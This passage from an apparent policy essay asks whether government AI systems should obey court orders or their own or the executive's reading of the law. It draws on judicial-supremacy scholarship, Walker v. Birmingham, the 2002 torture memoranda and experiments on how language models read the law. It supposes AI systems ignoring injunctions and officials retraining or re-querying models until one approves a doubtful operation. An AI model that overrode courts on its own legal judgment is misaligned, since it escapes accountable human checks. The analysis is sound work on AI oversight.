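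Alexander and Schauer start from the fact that people who disagree still have to live and act together. One of the law's main functions is to settle what they will do. A constitution settles it for longer than a statute does, because it is harder to change, and officials follow it even where they think it is wrong. In a later reply to critics, *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000), they gave the example of Bill Clinton, who accepted that the Twenty-Second Amendment barred him from a third term.

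But constitutional text is often unclear, so the original disagreement becomes one about what the text means. If every official acts on his own reading, the constitution settles very little, so someone's reading has to bind the others. For an official who already obeys a constitution he thinks is wrong in places, obeying an interpretation he thinks is wrong is only a small further step.

Alexander and Schauer give this job to the Supreme Court because its members serve for life, usually follow their own precedents and take up questions only through established procedures. They concede that the Court's greater stability is an empirical claim that neither they nor their critics had properly tested. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that the Constitution's text and history do not give the Court this role. They think a constitution is authoritative because people now accept it, and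 most Americans appear to have accepted the rule in *Cooper* too.

People can obey a rule and still say it is wrong. A driver can keep to 55 miles an hour while publicly condemning any limit below 70. Justice Frankfurter made a similar distinction in his separate opinion in *Cooper*: "Criticism need not be stilled. Active obstruction or defiance is barred." Likewise, a state AI that thought a judge had misread the hearing statute could write a memorandum for the agency's appeal while keeping the plane on the ground.

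Critics such as Neal Devins and Louis Fisher doubt that having one final interpreter makes a country more stable. They argued that give and take between the Court and the elected branches produces better decisions and more stability in the long run. Alexander and Schauer could not rule this out, but they answered with the example of a police officer who dislikes the rules on search warrants. If he could treat Supreme Court opinions as advice, he would probably skip the warrant whenever he thought it would help him. The example is persuasive about police officers but less so about Congress, which debates in public and answers to voters. State AI would mostly do the kind of work police officers do, and would do it in every city at once.

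*Dred Scott* is a harder case for Alexander and Schauer. In that 1857 decision the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on slavery in the territories, and Abraham Lincoln refused to treat the ruling as binding on everyone. Alexander and Schauer allowed that he may have been right to disobey. Sherwin objected in *Ducking Dred Scott* that this turned a supposed rule into one consideration among others. They answered that the Court and Lincoln stood in different positions. They argued that an authority is right to demand complete obedience, because its rulings could not settle disputes if exceptions were allowed, but that the person receiving the demand cannot hand over his moral judgment and so may be right to refuse.

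This answer works for people because nobody has to write the exception down. Lincoln could refuse without Congress first passing a rule on when presidents may refuse. Designers of state AI have to decide in advance whether to include one. If they tell the AI to disobey monstrous rulings, its own view of what is monstrous becomes the final authority. Without the exception, it will deliver a fugitive slave to his owner whenever a court orders it to. A partial solution is to have the AI obey orders to stop, but leave handing a person over to someone else's custody to human officials, who could still refuse.

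### The case for a president who disobeys

In *The President and the Myth of Judicial Supremacy*, Paulsen (2018) rejects the settlement argument altogether. He argues that the three branches are equals under the Constitution and that each must follow its own best reading of it. Presidents have often acted on this view. Thomas Jefferson pardoned people convicted under the Sedition Act of 1798 because he thought the act void, although judges had upheld it. When Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the national bank's charter, he raised constitutional objections that the Supreme Court had rejected.

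Most scholars who admire these examples still say that a president must obey the judgment in a particular case. Paulsen calls this combination incoherent. He argues that if judgments bind the president and courts decide how far their judgments reach, judges could write their whole view of the law into a judgment and order the president to comply. But if the branches are equal, Paulsen sees no reason why a wrong judgment should bind the president when a wrong opinion does not.

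Paulsen illustrates the point with an imaginary new Sedition Act that is flagrantly unconstitutional. The courts uphold it and sentence him to death. On the usual view, the president may spare the next person convicted under the act but must execute Paulsen. But a president could pardon him without defying any court, as Jefferson pardoned people convicted under the real Sedition Act, so the example is weaker than it looks. The argument has more force in civil cases, where the pardon power does not help.

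Paulsen admits that a bad president could abuse the power he describes. He relies on Congress to impeach such a president, on the public to choose better ones, and on the moral force of judges' reasoning. These checks depend on the people who carry out the president's orders, because they may stop obeying. A Senate conviction removes a president only if soldiers and officials treat him as removed. If AI has replaced them and accepts the president's reading of the law, he can tell it that the conviction was invalid.

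Paulsen's theory also gives little support to an AI that follows its own reading. His argument is about officers who swear an oath to the Constitution and whom Congress or the voters can remove. An AI swears no oath and holds no office, so on his view it should presumably follow the executive-reading rule and carry out the reading of the officer it serves, even when that reading conflicts with an injunction.

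Paulsen also objects that the difference between an order to stop and an order to act often depends on how someone describes the case. *Dred Scott* stopped Congress from interfering with slaveholders' property, and it also sent a man back into slavery. This objection bears on the idea of building an AI that always obeys orders to stop but examines orders to act. The difference is easier to apply to a machine's physical movements, since a plane either takes off or stays where it is.

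### Judgments and opinions

A narrower position, between Paulsen's and *Cooper*'s, is that officials must obey a court's judgment but need not adopt its reasoning in other cases. A judgment is the formal decision of a case, and a court can issue an injunction as part of the judgment or before it. Merrill (1993), in *Judicial Opinions as Binding Law and as Explanations for Judgments*, found that most people already accepted the executive's duty to enforce valid final judgments, and that the controversy was over whether the executive must also follow the court's understanding of the law in later disputes with other people.

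A court needs to give little explanation to settle a dispute. *A Matter of Judgment, Not a Matter of Opinion* (Hartnett, 1999) quotes a standard form of judgment under which one named person shall recover $300,000 from another, with interest and costs. The early federal courts largely worked this way. A 1789 statute required clerks to record judgments and orders but did not mention opinions, and Congress did not provide for an official reporter of the Supreme Court's opinions until 1817. In the three terms before Hartnett wrote, the Supreme Court decided 248 cases summarily, most without an opinion.

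In *The Judgment Power*, Baude (2008) explains why a wrong judgment still binds the president. The Constitution gives courts the power to decide cases, and people in 1787 understood this to include deciding them finally, even when the judges made a mistake. But a judgment settles only the rights of the parties to the case, and the court must have jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over those parties and that kind of dispute. If a district court in California tried to preside over a president's impeachment trial, for example, its judgment would bind nobody.

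Baude also uses the jurisdiction limit to answer the charge of incoherence. Courts cannot give themselves unlimited power by writing it into a judgment, because a judgment outside their jurisdiction has no force. Paulsen had argued in earlier work that, under such a limit, a president could call every wrong decision outside the court's jurisdiction. Baude replies that no competent lawyer of the founding era understood jurisdiction that way, since the authority to decide a case normally includes the authority to decide which side is correct. This is a good answer for a president acting in good faith but a weaker safeguard against one acting in bad faith, so designers should be wary of letting the executive tell an AI which courts have jurisdiction.

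An advantage of the narrow position for state AI is that people who disagree about almost everything else accept it. Paulsen himself says that almost everyone regards a final judgment as binding on the parties, the executive and the legislature. Designers who tied AI to judicial opinions would be taking a side in a dispute that has divided American lawyers since before the Civil War. In the model Wasserman calls "judicial departmentalism", officials must obey judgments in particular cases but can interpret the Constitution for themselves. An AI that must follow court orders but not judicial opinions could serve a government that holds this view or one that accepts *Cooper*.

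Requiring AI to obey only court orders also keeps a single district judge from changing the law for every government AI at once. An AI that had to obey everything judges say would first have to work out which parts of an opinion were binding. Opinions include background, hypothetical examples and replies to the losing side, and lawyers often disagree about which parts decided the case. Separating them requires the kind of legal judgment that the court-order rule is supposed to avoid.

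The narrow position harms people who have not sued. Faubus complained that he had not been a party to *Brown*, which shows how an official could use that position to resist a ruling one lawsuit at a time. A human bureaucracy would need staff willing to repeat an act that a court had just condemned, while an AI could repeat it against thousands of people with almost no effort. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), as Baude explained on the podcast Battle of the Branches, the Supreme Court limited injunctions that block a policy for everyone instead of only for those who sued. This made the problem worse for people challenging the federal government. The government's lawyer in that case promised to respect the Supreme Court's opinions as well as its judgments, according to Executive Functions' *The Solicitor General Embraces Judicial Supremacy*, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

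Designers can reduce this drawback without making every opinion binding. They could have the AI follow clear Supreme Court precedent by default when no court order exists yet. In Little Rock, that default would have kept an AI-run Guard away from the school from the start, because *Brown* had already rejected the policy the governor was enforcing. An injunction would still override the default in either direction.

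### When an order stops binding

Courts make many mistakes, so we need to know how far a duty to obey them extends. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). On the evening of 10 April 1963, officials in Birmingham, Alabama, asked a state judge to stop civil rights marches planned for Easter weekend. Without hearing the other side, he granted an injunction that forbade marching without a permit. A city ordinance let Birmingham refuse permits for reasons as vague as "decency, good order, morals or convenience". When an organiser had asked about a permit a week earlier, the police commissioner, Bull Connor, had threatened to "picket" her over to the city jail.

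Eight ministers, including Martin Luther King Jr., defied the injunction. The judge sentenced each of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine, and refused to consider whether the ordinance or his own order was constitutional. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions 5–4. The majority accepted that both the ordinance and the injunction raised substantial constitutional questions, but held that the ministers should have asked a court to lift the injunction before they marched. The majority reasoned that they had to obey even a mistaken injunction until a court reversed it, because "no man can be judge in his own case".

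The majority left some exceptions open. It noted that the judge had jurisdiction, that the injunction was not "transparently invalid" and did not have only a frivolous claim to validity, and that the case would have looked different if the ministers had challenged the order and met "delay or frustration". Chief Justice Warren objected in dissent that the city had in effect copied an unconstitutional ordinance into an injunction and so put it beyond challenge. Timing also mattered, since a ruling in May would have been no use for a march on Good Friday. In 1969 the Court reversed the conviction of one of the same ministers under the ordinance itself, so a marcher could win his case after ignoring the ordinance but still go to jail for ignoring an injunction that repeated it.

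*Walker* is hard to defend as a rule for people protesting against a government that controls the local courts, but much easier to defend as a rule for the government itself. An agency has lawyers on call who can ask for a stay the same night, and it usually loses only time by waiting. The exception for delay should therefore rarely apply to an agency's AI. The exception for transparently invalid orders is easier to justify, because someone could forge an order, or a traffic court could forbid an air force to defend the country. Designers could limit this exception to defects that the AI can identify without studying the merits, such as a missing signature or an order from plainly the wrong kind of court. In any closer case, the AI would obey while the agency appealed.

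### Whether a court's authority carries over to a machine

People accept a court's decision partly because of how the court reached it. Both sides usually get a hearing, the judge works for neither side, and the loser can appeal. None of this happens when an AI forms a view of the law inside an agency. But an AI that only carries out the court's decision doesn't decide the dispute itself. Baude quotes the founding-era lawyer James Wilson, who called the executive's duty to carry out judgments ministerial, meaning that the executive may not reconsider who should have won. A marshal who seizes a debtor's car under a court order doesn't need to decide whether the debt is owed. He relies on the court's authority, and an AI carrying out an order can do the same.

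A court order gives an AI authority only on the points the court has decided. After *Brown*, the Supreme Court told district judges to secure a "prompt and reasonable start" and to end segregation "with all deliberate speed". Those phrases left the school board to choose which grades to start with and how many years to take. An AI that filled in such details would be making policy, and the court's decree would not make its timetable legitimate. It should take vague orders back to the court for clarification or ask an accountable official to choose.

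Machine obedience could also hide a loss of public consent. In *Cooper*, Frankfurter wrote that compliance with the Court's decisions has often depended on "active support by state and local authorities". Judges who need that support have a reason to persuade people, and they find out quickly when they have failed. Automatic obedience would remove that incentive and the practical check on judges that Forethought's researchers worry about losing. This is a reason to keep a way for elected officials to change the law that courts apply, and to be especially careful with orders that expand a court's own powers. It does not support the own-judgment rule, since voters have no more control over an AI's private reading of the law than over a judge's.

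The argument from legibility is stronger. After 20 September 1957, anyone standing outside Central High School could tell whether the Guard was obeying the injunction by seeing whether soldiers were blocking the students. It is far harder to check whether the justices reasoned correctly in *Cooper*, and scholars were still disputing that sixty years later. Outsiders would have the same trouble with an AI that followed its own reading of the law. It could publish a fluent legal argument for keeping the soldiers at the door, and most citizens would not know whether to believe it.

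A public order also lets people act together. Officials who see an AI ignore an injunction know that others can see it too, so they can all respond without first agreeing on constitutional theory. This works only if they can observe the AI's conduct. Reporters don't crowd the gate of a detention centre, so outsiders would need records of what the AI did that the agency could not edit. Vague orders also weaken the argument, because two honest observers can disagree about what "deliberate speed" requires.

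### If the AI reads the law better than judges

If a future AI system could interpret the law better than any judge, lawyers who defer to courts because judges are experts would have a reason to defer to the AI instead.

Alexander and Schauer draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's work on authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first's directives than by weighing those reasons himself. A directive that passes this test replaces the second person's own weighing. Raz compared it to an arbitrator's decision. If two people in a dispute agree to accept the decision, and the loser later ignores it because he still thinks he was right, he defeats the purpose of going to an arbitrator.

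If an AI read the law better than judges do, and its only reason for action were to get the law right, judges would fail Raz's test and the AI would do better to trust itself. But Raz also recognised that an authority can be useful because it coordinates people, even if it knows no more than they do. State AI has a reason to act in step with other officials, and with citizens who disagree about the law, and it can't do that just by being right. Alexander and Schauer (2000), in *Nonjudicial Interpretation of the Constitution*, make the same point about human officials. They ask whether a system with one authoritative interpreter gives better results over time than one in which every official decides for himself, rather than whether the Supreme Court is the "better" interpreter.

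Suppose a state and the federal government each have an AI that controls soldiers. Each AI reads the law correctly 95 per cent of the time, and courts do so 80 per cent of the time. There are 1,000 disputes, each with two possible answers, and the AIs make their mistakes independently. If both follow their own readings, they will disagree in about 95 disputes (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 1,000), and each time two armed forces will act on opposite views of the law. Both AIs will be wrong in only two or three disputes. If both obey the courts, there will be no such standoffs, but about 200 disputes will end with the wrong answer. Obeying the courts is therefore better if a standoff is a little more than twice as bad as a wrong ruling. In Little Rock, a standoff could have meant the Guard and the Army shooting at each other, which would have been much more than twice as bad.

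If both governments used the same model, their systems would almost never disagree, so the AI would coordinate the soldiers without a court. But it would not settle the dispute among people. Faubus's supporters would have had no more reason to accept a verdict from the federal government's software than one from the justices, and they could not have argued their case before it or appealed. To give them a verdict they might accept, a legislature would have to turn the AI into a new court, with public hearings, reasons for its decisions and a way to correct its mistakes.

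Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones also helps define the exceptions. If someone adds thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the answer is clearly wrong, even if it is off by very little. An answer that is off by thousands may look reasonable until somebody redoes the sum. A person can therefore reject a clear mistake without redoing the authority's work, but has to redo it to find a great mistake that isn't clear. The same distinction supports letting an AI refuse a transparently invalid order while denying it a general power to refuse orders it considers badly wrong, because it could identify those only by deciding the case again.

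An AI that is highly skilled at reading the law will find more of these hidden mistakes than any human official, so making it obey does more harm as it improves. Schauer, writing alone, weighs the harm of empowering bad officials to make bad decisions against the harm of preventing good officials from making good ones. Designers face the same choice without a reliable way to tell which kind of AI they have built. They can avoid much of the harm of obedience by letting the AI argue while it obeys. It could alert the judge to an error within minutes of a ruling, draft the appeal and publish its reasons, and the court could correct the error the same day.

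## The 2002 interrogation memoranda: government lawyers judging their own side's case

The lawyers who approved the Saturday flight work for the agency that wants the plane to leave. The best-documented American example of what can go wrong in that position is from August 2002, when lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the White House and the CIA how much pain an interrogator could lawfully cause.

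### What the Office of Legal Counsel does

The Office of Legal Counsel answers legal questions for the President and the federal agencies. Its acting head, David Barron, told the staff in *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) that their core function was to give "controlling advice". An agency usually sends its question with its own legal analysis. Two of the office's lawyers draft an answer, a second deputy reviews it, and the office issues a signed opinion. If two agencies disagree, each normally sees the other's arguments, but when a single agency wants permission for something, there may be nobody to argue against it.

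Officials follow these opinions partly because the President and the Attorney General stand behind them, and partly because the Justice Department would find it hard to prosecute someone for doing what its own lawyers had called legal. Jack Goldsmith, who led the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, called this the power to give out "get-out-of-jail-free cards". The department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, quotes him in its *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009). Barron added that the Office of Legal Counsel often handles new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve, so its advice may be the final word.

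In 2004, nineteen former lawyers from the Office of Legal Counsel argued in a statement of principles that the office should not simply find plausible arguments for whatever the President wanted. They also warned against treating "lawful" as meaning "likely to escape judicial condemnation". A rule that has a government AI judge legality by predicting what courts would do has the same flaw if the prediction includes the chance that no judge will ever hear the case.

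### How "severe pain" came to mean organ failure

In spring 2002 the United States captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members. The agency wanted to use harsh methods to question him, but torture abroad is a federal crime, which Congress had defined as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. In April the CIA asked the Office of Legal Counsel what the law prohibited. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, did most of the drafting, and Jay Bybee, its head, signed two memoranda on 1 August.

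Congress had not defined "severe pain". The drafters looked for the phrase elsewhere in federal law and found it in statutes on medical benefits, which list it as a possible symptom of an emergency that could damage an organ if untreated. From this they concluded that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain that accompanies "serious physical injury, such as death or organ failure".

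This was a poor inference, because the benefits statutes help determine when a patient needs urgent care and don't imply that lesser pain isn't severe. A kidney stone can be agonising without destroying the kidney, and some organs fail with little pain. Patrick Philbin, another deputy, told Yoo he disliked the borrowed language because no identifiable level of pain precedes organ failure.

The rest of the opinion narrowed the crime further. Mental suffering counted only if it caused lasting psychological harm. An interrogator who believed in good faith that he would cause no such harm lacked the required intent, and he could support that belief by consulting experts. In late July the CIA sent the office reports that similar methods had done no lasting harm to American military trainees, who, unlike detainees, knew that the exercise would end.

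The memorandum's last two sections covered interrogators who went beyond even these limits. Yoo and Bybee wrote that applying the torture statute to interrogations conducted under the President's powers as commander in chief "may be unconstitutional". They added that necessity or self-defence might excuse an interrogator who broke the statute. If the first claim was right, the long argument about severe pain hardly mattered, because the President could authorise such pain anyway.

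The ethics investigators reconstructed how these sections got into the opinion. On 13 July Michael Chertoff, who ran the department's Criminal Division, refused to promise the CIA in advance that nobody would face prosecution. Two days later Yoo told a colleague that the opinion would not address defences or the commander-in-chief argument. On 16 July Yoo met White House lawyers, after which he and the colleague began writing about both subjects. When Philbin said the sections were unnecessary, Yoo answered, "They want it in there."

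The investigators thought it likely that someone at the White House meeting had asked for the additions, perhaps because of Chertoff's refusal. Yoo recalled instead that the office's own lawyers had thought something was missing. Most of his emails had disappeared, so the investigators could not settle the point. Either way, the late changes gave the client more protection and were made despite a colleague's objection.

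In the second memorandum, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), Bybee answered the CIA's questions about particular methods. Yoo had already cleared six of them by telephone, including slapping a prisoner, pushing him into a wall and shutting him in a cramped space. The written opinion also approved waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Years later, Yoo told the investigators, "I had actually thought that we prohibited waterboarding."

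The FBI stayed out of such interrogations, and Daniel Levin, who represented it at the 13 July meeting, said its agents would take no part even if lawyers found the interrogations legal. They could refuse because the office's opinions permit actions without requiring them. An AI interrogator under the executive-reading rule would have had no legal reason to refuse once Bybee had signed. Its designers would have needed to give it some other reason, such as a fixed ban on hurting prisoners.

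### Withdrawal without punishment

The first memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004, and Goldsmith withdrew it that month. Levin, by then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, replaced it on 30 December with *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004), which removed or corrected much of the original analysis.

The correction did not end the programme. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, who was then running the office, signed new opinions concluding that the CIA's methods were lawful both separately and in combination. The opinions were not all rejected until January 2009, when the new president, Barack Obama, told officials that they could not rely on any interpretation of interrogation law the department had issued between 11 September 2001 and the end of the Bush administration.

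In July 2009 the Office of Professional Responsibility concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duty to give candid advice. It planned to notify the state bars that license them, which could have led to disbarment. David Margolis, a senior department official, overruled the office. In *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, Margolis (2010) reasoned that misconduct requires breaking a known and unambiguous standard, and that the investigators had not identified one. He added that he was not endorsing the memoranda. According to Mother Jones' *OPR* (2010), he found that both men had shown "poor judgment" and called Yoo's case a "close question".

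The investigators also made a legal mistake when they wrote in a draft that they knew of no authority for interpreting a phrase by looking at an unrelated statute. Yoo and Bybee replied in May 2009 with a standard treatise and a list of cases. By July the investigators had conceded that such authority existed, though they still called this comparison unreasonable because the benefits statutes neither resembled the torture statute nor explained what "severe pain" meant. Yoo and Bybee had a motive to find the error, and they got it corrected in under three months. Abu Zubaydah's lawyers had no chance to challenge the 2002 opinion in the same way before the CIA relied on it.

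### What an outside court would have changed

The circumstances can explain what happened even if Yoo was sincere. The President chooses the head of the office and can dismiss them. Its lawyers wrote in secret about a prisoner who had nobody to argue for him, and had little reason to expect a judge would ever review the result. A lawyer in that position can persuade himself of a weak argument because nobody with an interest in defeating it sees it.

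A court hearing would have removed most of these conditions. Presidents also appoint federal judges, but they cannot dismiss them and normally cannot choose which judge hears a particular case. The prisoner's lawyer would have attacked the medical-benefits argument and cited the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a leading precedent on presidential power that Yoo and Bybee had not discussed. The judge would normally have published the reasons for the ruling.

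But the CIA held Abu Zubaydah in secret, and he had no way to sue. A rule that let an AI proceed unless a court ordered it to stop would therefore have protected him no better than a rule that made it follow the executive's reading of the law. Congress could address this by requiring an advance check, like the court veto that Forethought suggests for military AI. The hearing could be closed if necessary, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the prisoner.

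In summer 2025, military and civilian lawyers were questioning a plan to attack boats suspected of smuggling drugs. The Office of Legal Counsel then wrote a classified opinion. Three officials told The Intercept (2025) that it was meant to shield service members from prosecution. According to two sources, its theory was that the drugs were lawful military targets because they earned money for cartels with which the United States was in armed conflict.

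That theory works only if the armed conflict exists. The New York Times, quoted in *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump's Claims* (Goddard, 2025), reported that this premise "derives heavily from assertions that the White House itself has put forward". The client had supplied the fact that decided the answer. Similarly, in 2002 the CIA had supplied the office's information about Abu Zubaydah and the likely effects of the interrogation methods.

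By the end of September 2026 the boat strikes had killed 234 people. On 30 September a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, gave the government two weeks to show him the Justice Department's opinion on the strikes privately, as Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*. Engelmayer found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy", in a passage that the plaintiffs quote in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret* (2026). But the plaintiffs had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, so the judge was deciding whether the public could read the opinion. His order did not stop the strikes, and an AI aiming the missiles could have continued them while obeying every court order.

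Publishing an opinion helps only if people can read it in time. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 the department released a redacted opinion on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after the operation had taken place. Analysts at Just Security, an online forum on national security law, found that the opinion relied heavily on the President's own determinations of fact and law.

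### Experiments on lawyers and judges

Two sets of experiments help separate the effect of having a client from the effect of having political views. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) assigned 391 students in classes at two leading American law schools to argue for the government, argue for the defendant, or act as judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing on insider trading. Most received their roles less than an hour before he asked them who would win.

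Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 per cent of those who had argued for the defendant and 40 per cent of the student judges. Because the sides were assigned at random, the 30-point gap between them must have come from the roles. In the last two semesters, Spamann reminded a random half of the students to answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among those in the same-day exercises who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

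Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, found the same tendency after moot court competitions at four law schools, where students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured their assigned side. Unlike these students, government lawyers can often choose their clients, and someone who already agrees with a president is more likely to take the job.

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the influence of political sympathy instead. They gave legal problems to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve had broken a ban on depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that aid workers had left the water for migrants crossing the border illegally, and half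 read that construction workers building a border fence had left it for themselves, a difference that had no bearing on what "junk" or "debris" meant.

Whether the workers were aid workers or construction workers still changed the public's answers. Among people who favoured traditional hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77 per cent found a violation by the aid workers but only 41 per cent by the construction workers. Among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52 and 74 per cent. The judges did not show this pattern, and clear majorities of them found no violation in either version. Practising lawyers also resisted the bias, while law students showed a weaker form of it. On questions outside the law, such as the risks of climate change, the judges divided along cultural lines much as the public did.

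Legal training seems to somewhat reduce the influence of a person's politics on their legal judgment, at least on fairly technical questions. It may do less to reduce the influence of having a client. Spamann tested students, who may be easier to sway than experienced lawyers, but he cites earlier research in which practising lawyers also leaned towards their own side when predicting the outcomes of their cases. The judges in Kahan and colleagues' study had no client and faced no threat of removal by a president. Their results are therefore a reason to trust independent judges over the government's lawyers, but they are little evidence of how judges on a captured court would decide.

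Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case may work better against bias than a reminder. Spamann describes an earlier experiment in which people who did this lost the bias. They were not lawyers and the dispute was not about law, so the result may not apply to legal work. But the method takes little effort, and an agency could require it of a lawyer or an AI.

### Choosing a model instead of a lawyer

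In 2002 the White House had to work with people who could object, as Philbin, Chertoff and the FBI did. None of them stopped the interrogations in time, but the opinion eventually leaked and Goldsmith withdrew it.

A government that uses AI for legal advice could avoid most of this resistance. It could choose a model that usually favours presidential power, or instruct a more neutral one to assume that the country is at war. It could also build in decades of the executive's own views by retraining a model on the Office of Legal Counsel's past opinions. The office already gives those opinions great weight.

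Officials might be able to get the approval they want without altering a model. Suppose a doubtful operation has a 20 per cent chance of approval each time an official asks a different model or rewords the question. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The official can then file the favourable answer and delete the rest. Answers from similar models would not be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but asking again takes almost no effort. A human lawyer who refuses, by contrast, may remember the request, resign over it or tell Congress.

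Once officials had the legal interpretation they wanted, they could apply it to every copy of the model. The reasoning in the August 2002 opinion did not reach the Defense Department in a separate memorandum until March 2003. If the CIA and the military used the same legal model, one update would change both on the same day, and no second deputy would be there to object to the medical-benefits argument. A contract that lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose would add to the danger if the government's own lawyers or model decided what was lawful.

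This is a serious problem for the own-judgment rule, because if the executive can select, instruct or retrain the AI, the AI's reading of the law in effect becomes the executive's. Retraining could also make an AI ignore court orders, but outsiders would detect that more easily.

Defenders of AI judgment can reply that a model need not be as partial as a president's lawyers. Its developer could finalize it before a dispute arises, publish its instructions and let outsiders test it. Nobody could then have picked it for its answer to that dispute, and it would have no career to protect. Unlike a staff of lawyers, it could also answer thousands of pairs of cases that differ only in who benefits, as in Kahan and colleagues' experiment, so testers could measure how often its reading of the law changes with the beneficiary. They could also ask it what "severe pain" means without mentioning the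 CIA.

Such a model would probably be an improvement on the secret opinions of 2002 and 2025. But it would need updates as the law changed, and whoever controlled them would have much the same power as a president who appoints the head of the Office of Legal Counsel. *Law-Following AI* proposes a test before deployment, but testers would also have to repeat their work after every update and confirm that the agency was running the version they had tested.

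Facts are a harder problem, because even a perfectly neutral model might approve the boat strikes in good faith if it accepts the White House's claim of an armed conflict. To check that claim, the model would need evidence from people the government does not control and somebody with a reason to challenge the government's account. A court can hear both. Where no case can reach a court in time, an agency could at least have a model fixed in advance write the strongest argument against its lawyers' opinion, then send the argument and the opinion to an inspector general or a congressional committee before anyone acts.

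## Experiments on how language models read the law

An agency can already get a second opinion on its lawyers' memorandum from a language model in seconds. The own-judgment rule goes much further than advice, because the AI would act on its opinion.

Whether that is wise depends on four properties of the models, which researchers have mostly tested separately. Accuracy is how often a model gets the law right. Stability is whether it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. Resistance to pressure is whether its answer and conduct stay the same when the person giving orders wants something else. Agreement between models is how often models from different developers reach the same conclusion. Models can have one property without the others. For example, a model that always sided with the government would be perfectly stable even when it was wrong, and two models that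 had learned the same mistake would agree on it.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

Models' marks in law exams have risen quickly. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5's best mark in law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 received several A+ grades in spring 2025. Longer legal writing was harder for the models of that time. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three of them on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. None passed the written judgment section, where GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 30, and Bielik, a Polish model, 8.

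Exams rarely test what happens when sympathy conflicts with the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) studied this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. A senior officer was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that required this proof, and the rest received one that said it was unnecessary. In some versions the officer was remorseful and had later worked for reconciliation, while in others he was unrepentant and had ridiculed the tribunal.

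The officer's remorse had no clear bearing on the legal question, but it seems to have swayed the judges. When the precedent supported the conviction, all of them upheld it for the unrepentant officer, but only 40 per cent did for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for the unrepentant officer and in all 25 for the remorseful one. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so readers could not have detected its influence.

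When the precedent pointed towards reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time. This was not clearly an error, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. But Posner and Saran suspect that the model learned a bias towards upholding convictions from real appeals, most of which fail. A similar bias in government AI would favour whatever decision an official had already made.

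Posner and Saran then tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). A car accident has badly injured a passenger, and the court has valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, Nebraska law has no cap, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies. Some participants sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard, applying the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The original experiment, which gave the case to 61 federal judges, treated this as the state where both parties lived.

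| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law, as the designers defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' score understates how well they did. They had 50 minutes and no clerks. They also seem to have disliked the cap, since 31 per cent of them applied it, although the law called for it in 46 per cent of their cases. Posner and Saran doubt that all the departures from the expected answer were mistakes, because the South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh other connections. One judge noted that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place in Kansas and chose Kansas law, a defensible reading that was scored as wrong.

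GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard every time and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the shared home state. Its 50 per cent average came from applying one rule consistently rather than from guessing. If an agency used it in Wyoming, every such decision would be wrong.

GPT-5's perfect score is impressive, but its 200 runs were 25 repetitions of eight versions of one case. Even a perfect score on 200 unrelated cases would be statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or 150 mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. Both models with perfect scores are more than a year old, and their successors may well do better on harder cases.

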